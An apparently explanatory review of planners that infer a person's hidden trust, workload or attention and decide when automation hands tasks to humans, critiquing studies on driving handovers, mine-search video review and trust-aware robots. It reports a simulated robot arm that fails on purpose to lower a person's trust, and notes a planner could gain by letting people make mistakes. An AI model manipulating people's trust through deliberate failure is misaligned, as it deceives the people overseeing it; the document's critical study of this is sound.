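The belief about the driver determines how early the messages have to start. Suppose each message has a 50% chance of regaining a distracted driver's attention, and the target is at least a 99% chance that the driver is attentive. If the probability that the driver is distracted is 0.2, five messages are enough. If it is 0.8, seven are needed. The threshold now depends on time as well as belief, and once too little time remains for the messages, the car has to prepare to stop.

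Wray and colleagues tested the combined planner on road data from ten cities and found benefits from sharing the driving, but the model assumes that a human can drive on every road. The driver's condition affects whether the handover succeeds, but the route planner doesn't account for how well the person drives afterwards.

*Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017) provides some evidence that early warnings help human drivers. In this driving-simulator study, alerts sounded well before the request to take over. Drivers who heard these alerts looked at the road and put aside their other task earlier.

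A car can also test a driver's attention by asking a question. *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs* (Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues) studies a car that keeps driving but asks the person to identify objects it does not recognise. It can also ask about an object it has already identified, either to estimate the person's attention or to raise it. An error on such a question does no harm, whereas an error by the drone operator spoils a photograph.

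They tested the idea in an online game with usable data from 39 people, who also had to solve arithmetic problems for part of the time. The arithmetic slowed their answers by 364 milliseconds on average and lowered the share of correct ones by 7%. When the car had asked a practice question about the previous object, distracted players answered the next real question 154 milliseconds faster, but they were not significantly more accurate. In simulation, a planner that chose when to ask raised the share of correct answers by around 5.5%. However, the simulated driver came from a model in which questions raise attention and attention raises accuracy, and the experiment has not so far supported that effect on accuracy.

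Questions also make the driver's behaviour harder to interpret. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to look ahead at roadworks. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready". The glance may show that the driver understands the scene, or only that the driver did as asked.

A glance at the road can be much weaker evidence of attention when it follows a prompt. Suppose an attentive driver looks at the road unprompted with probability 0.9 and an inattentive one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, an unprompted glance multiplies the odds that the driver is attentive by 4.5. If a prompt raises the inattentive driver's probability to 0.8 and leaves the attentive driver's at 0.9, a glance multiplies the odds by only 1.125, so it is almost worthless as evidence. A planner that used the unprompted figures after every prompt would soon assign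 a high probability to the driver being ready. The model needs separate observation probabilities for each prompt, and a separate transition if the prompt also makes the driver more attentive.

Feng proposes that a car should ask the driver a question only if the answer is expected to improve the driving decision enough to justify the attention and time the question takes. Estimating that improvement requires experiments that assign prompts at random. Otherwise, prompts may appear to help only because the car used them in easier situations or with more responsive drivers.

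### When referrals create the workload

An automated system that refers difficult cases to a person can overload that person. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) solve this problem for automation that examines a batch of objects, each hostile or not, and decides which to refer. The person's error rates depend only on the number of objects referred, which the automation chooses, so the model needs no hidden operator state.

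The automation assigns each object a probability *p* of being hostile. An object's *referral index* is the expected loss from the automation's best answer minus the expected loss from the person's answer at a given load. For any fixed number of referrals, it is best to refer the objects with the highest indices. The algorithm finds this set for every permitted number of referrals and keeps the one with the lowest expected loss.

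In the experiment, the penalty was 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a missed hostile object. Participants had two minutes per round and followed a decision tree that, if applied correctly, detected 87% of hostile objects and raised a false alarm for 4.6% of the others. Kaza and colleagues found that the results roughly matched a simple model in which a person finishes ten objects per round and the system labels the rest at random. With 15 referrals, detection in the model falls to about 75% and false alarms rise to about 20%.

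| Probability that the object is hostile | Automation's expected cost | Index with 10 referrals | Index with 15 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.05 |

Referring an object that is almost certainly harmless is barely worthwhile at the lower load and does more harm than good at the higher load. Each extra referral also lowers the index of every other object, so the automation cannot simply refer every object that the person would normally handle better.

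In the final comparison, which had valid data from 14 people, the optimal policy had a clearly lower average cost than a *blind* policy, which always referred seven of the 30 objects, chosen at random. However, the blind policy is a weak baseline. In the paper's simulations, a policy that referred a constant number of objects but chose them by their indices did almost as well as the optimal one. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right objects rather than adjusting how many to refer.

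Participants could rest between rounds, which was meant to keep fatigue out of the results. Over a long shift, a number of referrals that was easy at the start could be too many by the end. Error rates would then depend on fatigue, which is hidden, as well as on load, so the planner would again need a belief about the operator's state.

### What the reward has to contain

In the drone example, the planner involves a person only to get more good photographs, so it would never need the operator if the automation succeeded 90% of the time. That may be acceptable for photographs, but many people want a human to decide certain questions even when a machine is more accurate. Whether a planner leaves those questions to a human depends on the reward and constraints its designers choose.

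The simplest addition to a planner's objective is the harm each error causes. In the radar experiment, penalties of 8 and 12 make a missed hostile object worse than a false alarm, which changes which cases go to the person. A planner that counted only correct answers would treat the two errors as equal. The right weights are often unclear, however. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) note that it is difficult to choose a weight between safety and efficiency before solving the problem. They therefore solve it for many weights and compare the combinations of safety and efficiency that each planning method can achieve. People can then choose from those combinations instead of setting a weight in advance.

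Authority is harder to express as a reward, because the planner can trade a reward for accuracy. Suppose the drone planner earns a bonus of 0.1 whenever the operator decides. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, but above that the automation still takes over. Wray and colleagues use a constraint instead. Their model specifies who is able to control the car in each state, and a policy that guarantees a capable controller at all times never gives up that guarantee for a faster route. A model could specify who is *permitted* to decide in the same way.

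A rule that a human must decide needs to come with a safe way to delay, because the human may be unfit to make the decision. If only the operator may take a photograph and the operator is almost certainly tired, the planner must either let the operator try, with a 30% success rate, or wait. In the driving model, the car can delay by pulling over.

Trying to build accountability into the rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose designers subtract an extra penalty *h* from the planner's reward for each bad photograph the automation takes, but not for those the operator takes. The automation's expected reward becomes 0.6 − 0.4*h*, and the threshold becomes (0.3 + 0.4*h*)/0.6. At *h* = 0.75 the threshold reaches 1, so the planner uses even an operator who is certainly tired, although that operator spoils seven photographs in ten and the automation would have spoiled four.

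Such a reward would favour handing over just before a likely crash. One expert quoted in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) stresses that drivers need enough warning to regain awareness of the situation. To reflect that, the planner's state has to include how much time and information the driver had, as well as who was in control, and the reward or constraints have to take that time and information into account.

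These planners also leave out much of what matters to the person. Steyvers and Mayer's model rewards only correctness, and in it a mistake made without advice raises engagement. A planner could therefore gain by letting someone make a mistake now so that they follow its advice later. The published results don't show their planner doing this, but the only penalty for it in the reward is the one lost point.

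The drone example also has no separate penalty for fatigue, which matters only because it spoils later photographs. No photographs follow the last task of a shift, so the planner gives no weight to the 9.4% chance that the work will tire an alert operator, even if that operator still has to drive home.

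## How does one complete planner work, and did it help its operators?

The mine-search study by Gupta and Srivastava covers every stage of such a planner, from collecting data on one group of people to making decisions for another. They first released it in 2023 and published a revised version in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* in 2025. People reviewing the clips scored higher when the planner chose the speed of each clip than when they chose it themselves. The study doesn't show whether tracking their workload contributed to the higher scores.

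### The search and the red light

The footage came from a simulated underwater vehicle that circled over randomly placed mines and thick vegetation in darkness, with a single lamp pointing down. Gupta and Srivastava divided 5,600 images into 56 clips, 8 for practice and 48 for the test. A clip took about 5 seconds at fast playback ("normal fidelity" in the paper) and 15 seconds at slow playback ("high fidelity"). The screen also showed how many clips were waiting.

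A green light beside the video turned red once per clip, at a random moment in the middle half. The reviewer had to press a key as soon as the light changed, and a slow reaction counted as a sign of high workload. If the reviewer missed the change, the program recorded the time from the change to the end of the clip as the reaction time, which could be up to 11 seconds at slow playback but less than 4 at fast playback.

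This side task resembles the *detection response task*, an international standard for measuring workload in drivers. *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload* describes the standard version, in which a light or buzzer goes off every 3 to 5 seconds. Drivers react more slowly and miss more signals as their workload increases. The side task gives one signal per clip, so it provides less evidence about workload than the standard version, which would give three or four in a 15-second clip.

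The method also has weaknesses. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, warn that responding to the signals itself affects how people perform. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, points out that people react slowly when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. Some researchers have interpreted slow reactions during automated driving as overload, and others as drowsiness.

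A reviewer whom the model places in the "high workload" state could therefore be bored. This matters less for planning than for psychology, because planning only requires predicting how well a reviewer in that state will perform and how each playback speed will change the state. Gupta and Srivastava list as a limitation that they did not ask participants how heavy their workload felt.

### Fitting a model of a state nobody can see

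The first of five groups, each with 20 people, supplied the data for the model. These reviewers could not choose the speed of the clips they watched. They alternated between four fast clips and four slow ones, and half the group started on slow. Assigning the speeds makes their effect on workload easier to estimate. If reviewers had chosen, overloaded people might have picked a particular speed, which would then have appeared to cause the overload.

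The model is an *input-output hidden Markov model* (IOHMM), which Bengio and Frasconi introduced for learning sequences in *An Input Output HMM Architecture*. An ordinary hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes from step to step and produces observations. An IOHMM adds an input that affects those changes. Here the input is the playback speed, the hidden state is workload, and the observations are the fraction of mines found, the number of false alarms and the reaction time to the light. Fitting the model gives the transition and observation probabilities that a POMDP needs.

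If the workload during each clip were known, estimating these probabilities would be a matter of counting. If the probabilities were known, Bayes' rule would give the likely workload. The fitting method, *expectation maximisation*, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess for all the probabilities.
2. For each clip, calculate the probability of each hidden state given the reviewer's whole record, including later clips.
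3. Use these probabilities as fractional counts to estimate a new set of transition and observation probabilities, with separate counts for each playback speed.
4. Repeat until the data stop becoming more probable under the model.

For one round of this in the drone example, suppose the current guess is the model from the earlier sections, with a 0.4 probability that the operator starts out tired. The operator takes a good photograph and then a bad one. A tired operator doesn't recover while working, so there are three possible histories of the operator's fatigue.

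| Condition during the two photographs | Probability of this history and these results | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, alert | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.906 × 0.1 = 0.049 | 0.29 |
| Alert, tired | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.094 × 0.7 = 0.036 | 0.21 |
| Tired, tired | 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.084 | 0.50 |

This record adds 0.50 to the count of operators who were alert during the first task and 0.21 to the count of those who then tired. The new tiring rate is the second count divided by the first, after each is summed over all records. This record by itself would give a rate of 0.42, far above the current guess of 0.094, so the method needs many records.

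The fit also uses later observations, which a planner does not have in time to act on. After the good photograph, a planner would estimate a 0.18 probability that the operator had been tired during the first task. The bad photograph that followed raises that estimate to 0.50.

Each round makes the data at least as probable as before, but the process can stop at a *local maximum*, where no small change helps although a better solution exists elsewhere. Bengio and Frasconi trained their model from 20 random starting points on each of seven language-recognition tasks. On two of the tasks, only two of the 20 attempts learned to classify all the training examples. The usual remedy is to try many starting points and keep the best result. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues, 2024) used 150 starting points for each standard model in its simulations.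 The mine-search paper does not give the number of starting points.

In the fitted model, reviewers under high workload reacted to the light more slowly and less consistently than those under normal workload. They also found a much smaller fraction of the mines at fast playback, but the difference was small at slow playback. Slow playback made reviewers more likely to return from high to normal workload, and fast playback made them more likely to go from normal to high.

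No false alarms occurred in the normal state, so Gupta and Srivastava set the probability of a false alarm in that state to zero. By Bayes' rule, a single false alarm then makes the planner certain that workload is high, however quickly the reviewer reacted to the light. A small positive probability would have avoided this.

### How many hidden states?

Expectation maximisation fits a model with a given number of hidden states but doesn't determine that number. Adding a state nearly always improves the fit, so researchers use criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

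AIC = 2*p* − 2 log *L*

BIC = *p* log *n* − 2 log *L*

Here *p* is the number of parameters, *L* is the probability of the data under the fitted model and *n* is the amount of data. The model with the lowest value is selected. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, explain that AIC is meant to select a model that predicts new data accurately, while BIC is meant to select the model most likely to be true.

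Gupta and Srivastava compared models with two, three and four workload states, and both criteria favoured two.

| Hidden states | AIC per reviewer | BIC per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 735.29 | 736.39 |
| 3 | 735.91 | 737.85 |
| 4 | 736.28 | 739.26 |

The differences look tiny because the published values are divided by 20, the number of reviewers. Without that division, the two-state model is better than the three-state model by about 12 points on AIC and 29 on BIC. The gaps between the two criteria imply that the two-state model was counted as having 22 parameters and the three-state model 39. The third state improved the fit by about 22 points, but AIC adds a penalty of 34 points for the 17 extra parameters.

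These criteria are less reliable for hidden Markov models than their wide use suggests. Dupont and colleagues note that nobody has derived a theoretical justification for using them to select the number of states. Pohle and colleagues show that they tend to select too many, because extra states can account for any pattern that the model leaves out, such as outliers or differences between individuals. When Dupont and colleagues added stray values to 0.5% of the data from a simulated three-state process, both criteria consistently selected more than three states. On movement data from eight narwhals, AIC selected eight states, the largest number tested, and BIC selected five. Dupont and colleagues' own method selected two, which they could interpret as searching an area and travelling.

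The criteria can also select too few states. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) describes a test on data simulated from a model with eight hidden states. BIC selected far too few, and AIC selected the right number nearly half the time. The data came from exactly the kind of model being fitted, so there were no neglected patterns for extra states to absorb.

In the mine search, the two-state model scored better on both criteria than the three- and four-state models. It was the smallest model tested, so a bias towards too many states cannot explain the result. A comparison with a one-state model would have been more important, because in that model performance depends only on playback speed and the planner has nothing hidden to track.

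Even if two states had scored better than one, the second state might not represent workload. Reaction times usually include a few very slow ones, and two bell curves fit such data better than one. The model also treats all 20 reviewers as alike, so a person who is always slow looks like someone who is always overloaded. Pohle and colleagues recommend combining the criteria with expert knowledge and checks on the fitted model. It would help to check whether individual reviewers move between the two states during a session or mostly stay in one.

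### From probabilities to a policy

The planner starts each session with the probability of high workload set to 0.338, which rounds to 0.3 on its eleven-point grid. On average, three times as many new clips join the queue during a slow clip as during a fast one.

When the reviewer watches a clip, the reward is

100 × (fraction of mines found) − 30 × (false alarms) − 2 × (clips waiting).

A reviewer who finds 80% of the mines, raises one false alarm and has five clips waiting earns 80 − 30 − 10 = 40 points. Delegating the same clip earns 30 − 2 × 4 = 22 points, where the 30 represents an automatic detector that finds 30% of the mines. The study did not use such a detector. Gupta and Srivastava assumed a low accuracy to keep the planner from delegating too much.

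Slow playback incurs a large queue penalty over time. Suppose a new clip arrives every ten seconds on average. Slow playback then leaves the queue one clip longer than fast playback, and the extra clip adds a 2-point penalty at every later decision until the reviewer catches up. If catching up takes ten clips, the penalty totals 20 points, as much as for missing a fifth of the mines in one clip.

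The planner also needs a finite list of observations to build the table of transitions. Gupta and Srivastava divided reaction times into steps of 25 milliseconds, the fraction of mines found into steps of 0.05 and false alarms into steps of 0.5. The planner then rounds updated beliefs to the nearest tenth and uses value iteration to find the best action for each queue length and belief.

Rounding probably does less harm here than it did for the resting drone operator, because each clip the reviewer watches provides three new measurements and delegation causes no slow change for rounding to cancel. The study didn't try a finer grid, although a step of 0.05 would have needed only 21 belief values per queue length instead of 11.

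The computed policy has this general pattern:

| | Workload probably normal | Workload probably high | Workload almost certainly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short queue | Fast | Slow | Slow |
| Long queue | Fast | Fast | Delegate |

Without the option to delegate, the bottom-right action is also fast playback. Slowing the video for an overloaded reviewer lets more clips pile up, but overloaded reviewers miss many more mines at fast playback, and slow playback makes them more likely to return to normal. The boundaries resemble the thresholds that Gupta and Srivastava proved for a known operator state.

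The model gives false alarms zero probability in the normal state, so a single false alarm raises the planner's belief that the reviewer is not in that state to 1. If the queue is long at that point, the planner delegates the next clip. Delegation gives no new evidence about the reviewer and, in the model, leaves workload unchanged, so the belief stays at 1. The planner keeps delegating until the queue is short enough to give the reviewer another clip.

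### What the four test groups scored

The other 80 participants tested the policy. All 100 came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies, and had completed at least 500 earlier studies with a 99% approval rate. They received $6 plus a bonus of up to $4. Reviewers chose what to do with each clip in two groups, and the planner chose in the other two. Delegation was also an option in one group of each kind. A reviewer's score was the total reward over 48 clips.

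| | Reviewers choose: mean (SD) | Planner chooses: mean (SD) | Gain | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without delegation | 1316.7 (447.0) | 1666.2 (417.1) | 26.5% | 0.017 |
| With delegation | 911.4 (380.7) | 1369.8 (325.3) | 50.3% | 0.001 |

Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only 20 people. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these figures are about 70 to 630 points for the first gain and about 230 to 690 for the second. The planner's policy was based on data from the first group and worked for people with no earlier data, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot calibrate a model for each operator.

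### Delegation lowered both scores

The 50.3% gain is the larger percentage, but it is measured from a much lower baseline. Allowing delegation lowered the average score by 405 points when reviewers chose and by 296 when the planner chose. The planner raised the average by 350 points without delegation and by 458 with it, and that difference of 108 points could easily be due to chance. With delegation, the planner's group scored only 53 points more than reviewers who chose for themselves and could not delegate.

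Reviewers seem to have used delegation badly. Gupta and Srivastava describe the reviewers' choices as somewhat random, and delegating unnecessarily loses many points. For example, a reviewer who would have found 80% of the mines in a clip without a false alarm loses 48 points by passing it to the detector.

The planner's lower score is harder to explain. If its model were correct, the option to delegate could not reduce its expected reward, because it could leave that option unused. Gupta and Srivastava suggest that the planner delegated clips because its model predicted that overloaded reviewers would do badly, while some people in the group without delegation stayed accurate even under high workload. The drop of 296 points, which they call marginal, is nearly as large as the planner's gain without delegation. Other possible contributors are the rule that one false alarm proves high workload,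 chance differences between the groups, and a mismatch in objectives, since the planner maximised discounted reward with no fixed end and the score is an undiscounted total over 48 clips.

Delegating every clip as soon as it arrived, with no backlog at the start, would earn 48 × 30 = 1,440 points. The planner's group scored slightly less than this with delegation (1,369.8), so it did no better than if nobody had watched any clips. Without delegation, the group scored more than 1,440. But if the detector's assumed accuracy had been 40% instead of 30%, delegating everything would have earned 1,920 points, more than any group scored. The value of a human reviewer in this experiment therefore depends heavily on the detector's accuracy, which nobody measured.

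### Why the planner may have won

The reviewers' own choices of playback speed hardly changed with the length of the queue. They tended to use slow playback when their estimated workload was low and fast playback when it was high, the reverse of the planner's policy. Gupta (2023), in *Optimal & Game Theoretic Feedback Design for Efficient Human Performance*, suggests that people mostly kept to one speed. In this explanation, those who cared about accuracy chose slow playback, which kept their workload normal, while those who cared about speed chose fast playback and became overloaded. The pattern would then arise because playback speed affected workload, not because reviewers responded poorly to their workload.

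Participants may also have been pursuing a different goal from the one the planner was optimised for. Their instructions were to maximise a score for finding mines and avoiding false alarms, and their bonus depended on their search performance and reaction times. They could see the queue and the reward function, but the planner had been optimised directly for a score that penalised every waiting clip. Some of its advantage could come from giving that penalty more weight than participants did.

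The reviewers who chose for themselves also had the extra task of pressing a key to select an option before every clip. In the planner's groups, the system set the speed automatically. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether reviewers would follow the planner's recommendations if they were free to ignore them.

None of these explanations depends on the planner tracking workload. The planner always kept the queue short, and a much simpler rule might have done the same, such as playing clips slowly when fewer than a fixed number are waiting and fast otherwise, or even playing every clip fast. The study didn't compare the planner with either rule, so its results cannot separate the benefit of tracking workload from the benefit of managing the queue.

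Another useful control would give each reviewer the sequence of speeds the planner chose for someone else. If the scores stayed the same, matching the speed to each reviewer's workload would have contributed little. Other researchers have begun to compare adaptive systems with simpler automation. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) tests a learned policy against rule-based automation on participants handling four tasks at once in a standard workload simulation.

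### The sensitivity tests

Gupta and Srivastava also changed parts of the model to see how much the reward depended on them. Errors of up to 40% in the workload transition probabilities changed the total reward by at most 4.83%. Random noise in the reaction times, with a standard deviation of up to 250 milliseconds, changed it by less than 1.5%. Much of this variation may be random, because larger errors did not always have larger effects. An error of 30% in the transition probabilities had less effect than one of 20%, and noise of 250 milliseconds had the same effect as noise of 50 milliseconds.

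They conclude that the policy is robust. That may be right, since the number of mines found and any false alarms still provide evidence about workload when reaction times are noisy. But the results would look much the same if knowing the workload hardly mattered and most of the reward came from managing the queue. Running the planner with its belief fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

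The tests do not cover several of the assumptions that matter most here, including the detector's 30% accuracy, the zero probability of false alarms and the use of two workload states. They also cannot show how the policy would perform over a working day. The 48 clips last 5 to 15 seconds each, or 4 to 12 minutes in total, which is too short for the fatigue of a long shift to build up.

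## What have planners for hidden trust, workload and attention found?

Other groups have built similar planners for hidden trust, workload or attention, and several have tested them on people. Most of the planners beat the rule they were compared with, or at least made the work feel easier. But almost none of the studies tried a simple rule that tracks nothing about the person, and such a rule might have done as well.

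### A robot that asks for help

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes the planner closest to the mine-search one. A simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks the person to take over with a joystick. If it tries alone, the person can interrupt and collect the object instead.

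The hidden state is the person's trust in the robot, which is either high or low. The planner observes whether an obstacle blocks the robot's path to the object, how the last attempt ended and whether the person interrupted. As in the mine search, the researchers fitted an IOHMM, converted the resulting POMDP to a belief MDP, discretised the belief and solved the MDP by value iteration.

The fitting data came from 33 people, who each supervised 71 attempts. The robot succeeded alone with probability 0.97 when the path was clear and 0.75 when it was obstructed. The table gives the fitted changes in trust after an obstructed object.

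| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds alone | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Robot fails, or the person interrupts | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Robot asks for help | 1.00 | 0.13 |

When the path was clear, success did not restore trust, but failure turned high trust into low trust with probability 0.71. The estimates for people with low trust are imprecise because low trust was uncommon. The estimated chance that asking for help restores trust is 0.13, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so asking may have no effect on trust.

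The robot earns 3 points for collecting an object alone, 1 for asking for help and 0 if the person interrupts, and loses 4 for a failure. Under the computed policy, the robot never asks for help when the path is clear. When the path is obstructed, it asks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73.

Mangalindan and colleagues interpret this as building trust by asking for help, but the immediate rewards are enough to explain the threshold. If the person lets the robot try an obstructed object, the attempt earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. People let it try with probability 0.94 when trust is high and 0.43 when trust is low. If *h* is the probability of high trust, trying beats asking on that object alone when

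1.25 × (0.43 + 0.51*h*) > 1,

which means when *h* is above 0.73. Planning ahead therefore hardly moved the threshold. In the fitted model, trying an obstructed object even restores low trust more often than asking does (with probability 0.29), because a success has such a large effect.

Another 18 people then worked with both this policy and one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score over 40 objects was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it (*p* = 0.0007). People also rated the robot as more trustworthy after working with the trust-aware policy (50.7 compared with 44.9).

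The 15-point difference in scores is larger than the fitted model predicts. Under that model, a robot that never asks should average about 75 points, and even one whose supervisor trusted it throughout would average only about 79. Some of the difference may be luck, since two extra failures lower the score by 14 points. People may also have been good at interrupting when the robot was about to fail, whereas in the model, interruptions don't depend on whether the attempt would have succeeded.

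In the baseline, which ignored trust, trying an obstructed object was worth an estimated 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. Always asking when the path is obstructed was therefore almost as good by that estimate. The study did not test this rule, which needs no belief about trust.

The published belief update also does not use Bayes' rule to account for distrustful people interrupting more often. It treats an interruption only as a bad experience that may lower trust. If *h* is 0.8 and the person interrupts at an obstructed object, the published formula lowers *h* to 0.56. A distrustful person interrupts with probability 0.57 and a trusting one with probability 0.06, so a full update would lower *h* to 0.28. The robot would then have to ask for help seven or eight times, instead of four, before *h* passed the threshold again.

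To check whether their hidden state represents trust, the researchers asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each shelf. The model's median estimate rose with the rating, but nobody gave a rating below 3, so the "low" state may mean moderate trust. The estimated chance of starting with low trust was 18% in this study and 94% in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), which fitted the same kind of model to 16 people. That paper suggests that its participants' age and the failures they saw during practice may be responsible. A planner that took its starting belief from one of these studies would be badly wrong in the other.

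### Easy objects first

A robot can also influence trust by the order in which it does tasks. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. A person watched each attempt and could step in to move the object. Clearing the glass earned the most points, but breaking it carried the largest penalty, so people who did not yet trust the robot often stepped in.

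The hidden state is trust on a scale from 1 to 7, and the planner infers it from whether the person steps in. Seven levels are more than most such models use, but the researchers could fit them to a direct measure, because the 222 people who supplied the data answered a trust questionnaire after every object. A belief grid with a step of 0.1 would need 8,008 points for seven states. The researchers instead used SARSOP, a solver that concentrates on the beliefs a planner is likely to reach.

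Under the resulting policy, the robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison policy, which ignored trust, started with the most valuable object. Chen and colleagues tested both policies on 201 people who watched videos of the robot online and on 20 people in a laboratory with a real arm. The trust-aware policy earned significantly more reward in both experiments.

| Reduction in how often people stepped in | Online | Real robot |
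|---|---|---|
| Fish can | 54% | 100% |
| Wine glass | 31% | 71% |

These results support starting with low-risk objects, but they do not show that the robot needed to track each person's trust. The robot never failed in these tests, so a fixed order of bottles, can and glass would presumably have worked as well, although the model was useful for finding that order.

The evidence that trust improves predictions of when people step in is also only modest. Adding trust to the model of human behaviour raised the log-likelihood from −156.40 to −153.37, which is worth about 6 points of AIC. The trust model has at least three more parameters, and the AIC penalty of at least 6 points for these roughly cancels the gain or outweighs it. This check is rough because the researchers fitted the models by Bayesian methods.

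Tracking trust matters more in the paper's simulations of an unreliable robot. The robot drops the glass nine times in ten, so letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, and the person should step in. The robot can also fail on purpose. The best policy starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If the person lets it continue, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person is more likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. If the person steps in at the can, the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose.

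Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, while a policy that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The simulations show that more trust is not always better, but nobody has tested the deliberate failures on people. A spoken warning would be a more honest way to lower trust, but the arm could not speak.

### How much should a system explain?

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) changed how much a robot explained rather than what it did. In an online game, people searched buildings that might contain gunmen. The robot inspected each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and its report was right 70% of the time. With low transparency, the person saw only the report and the recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had detected, and high transparency also added seven thermal images.

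More information can help people spot the robot's mistakes, but it takes longer to read. The model therefore has two hidden variables, trust and workload, each either high or low. The planner infers trust from whether the person follows the advice, and workload from how long the decision takes. The researchers estimated the probabilities from data on 196 people, fitting the trust and workload models separately and assuming that neither variable affects the other. They then solved the combined model with QMDP.

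In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the advice 97.9% of the time, while a person with low trust rejects it 99.7% of the time. Starting from even odds, one decision to follow the advice raises the probability of high trust to 0.997. "Trust" in this model is therefore almost the same as the person's last decision, and a planner that stored only that decision would have nearly as much information. Response time is less conclusive evidence of workload. The fitted curves imply that people answer within 1.19 seconds about 85% of the time when workload is low and 19% when it is high.

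Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people, tested three adaptive policies that gave different weights to good decisions and quick responses. Among the fixed transparency levels, high produced the best decisions, while low and medium produced faster responses. The adaptive policies fell between high and low transparency on both measures. One led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency.

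Akash and colleagues say this lets designers choose their preferred balance. However, a system that picked high or low transparency at random for each building might also give intermediate results. To show that adapting to the person helps, they would need to find that their policy leads to better decisions than random selection at the same response time.

The thermal images were valuable because they let people find out when light armour was safe. In the game, searching a building in light armour takes 3 seconds if the building is safe and 23 if it is not, while searching in heavy armour always takes 7. Following a recommendation to wear light armour therefore takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, so without further information people would do better to ignore it and wear heavy armour everywhere.

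### Signals from the heart and eyes

Researchers in Toulouse have used physiological signals to track a person even when they are not making a decision. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Automated Agents Teaming* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020) reviews several of the group's planners. In one 2016 experiment, volunteers helped robots identify targets while memorising a series of digits, and an eye tracker estimated whether they were available to help. The volunteers did better on the memory task when the planner used the eye tracker, and the robots' mission rewards stayed about the same.

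This comparison comes close to isolating the value of observing the operator, because both versions used a planner. But Chanel and colleagues attribute the better memory scores to the planner doing the identification itself when it estimated that the volunteer was busy. Making fewer requests, even at random times, might also have improved the scores. The figures for how accurately the robots and people identified targets were also invented.

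Two other planners in the review have only simulation results. One, from 2015, used eye movements and heart signals to detect people so absorbed in one task that they would miss an alarm. The other used mouse clicks and key presses from an online firefighting game to choose when a robot should drive itself.

The firefighting project began with a proposal by Drougard, Chanel and colleagues (2017), *Mixed-initiative mission planning considering human operator state estimation based on physiological sensors*. In a ten-minute mission, a person and a robot put out burning trees. The person also has to repair and refill a water tank, whether the robot is driven manually or autonomously. A POMDP would use eye tracking and heart rate to choose between the two driving modes and to decide when to show alarms.

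### Fewer requests for a busy pilot

Before testing that planner on people, the group tried a related one in *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction* (Singh, Roy and Chanel, 2022). Thirteen people without piloting experience flew a simulated aircraft while drones sent them requests on a tablet. The requests included searching images for people and setting radio channels. Every six seconds, the planner could hold back either kind of request, both or neither.

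The hidden state is high or low workload, which a classifier estimates from heart rate and its variability. The planner observes the pilot's performance and the current requests directly. The classifier is right only about 65% of the time, so one reading is weak evidence, and the belief combines many. Starting from even odds, four "high workload" readings in a row raise the probability of high workload to about 0.90. But a pilot under high workload produces a "low" reading about a third of the time, so reaching 0.90 would typically take around a dozen readings, or more than a minute. Successive heart readings also tend to be similar, so evidence builds up more slowly than it does in the model.

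Participants reported less effort, frustration and mental demand with the planner than when every request arrived immediately. They also flew better, but their overall performance score, which included the requests, did not improve significantly. The planner had no significant effect on heart rate or heart rate variability.

Sending people fewer requests should make their work feel lighter, whether or not the system tracks their workload. Singh and colleagues did not compare the planner with one that held back the same number of requests at random. The model also assumed that the drones could manage without the pilot, but the reward did not measure how well they did. The planner was meant to relieve the pilot, but workload in its model changes with probability 1/50 at every step, whatever the planner does.

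### The firefighting robot on trial

*Offline Risk-sensitive RL with Partial Observability to Enhance Performance in Human-Robot Teaming* (Angelotti, Lounis and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the firefighting planner on 26 people. The hidden state is whether the person and robot are currently performing well. Every ten seconds, a classifier estimates it from heart signals, eye movements, key presses and the state of the mission. The planner keeps a belief about this state and switches the robot from manual to automatic driving when the probability of good performance becomes too low.

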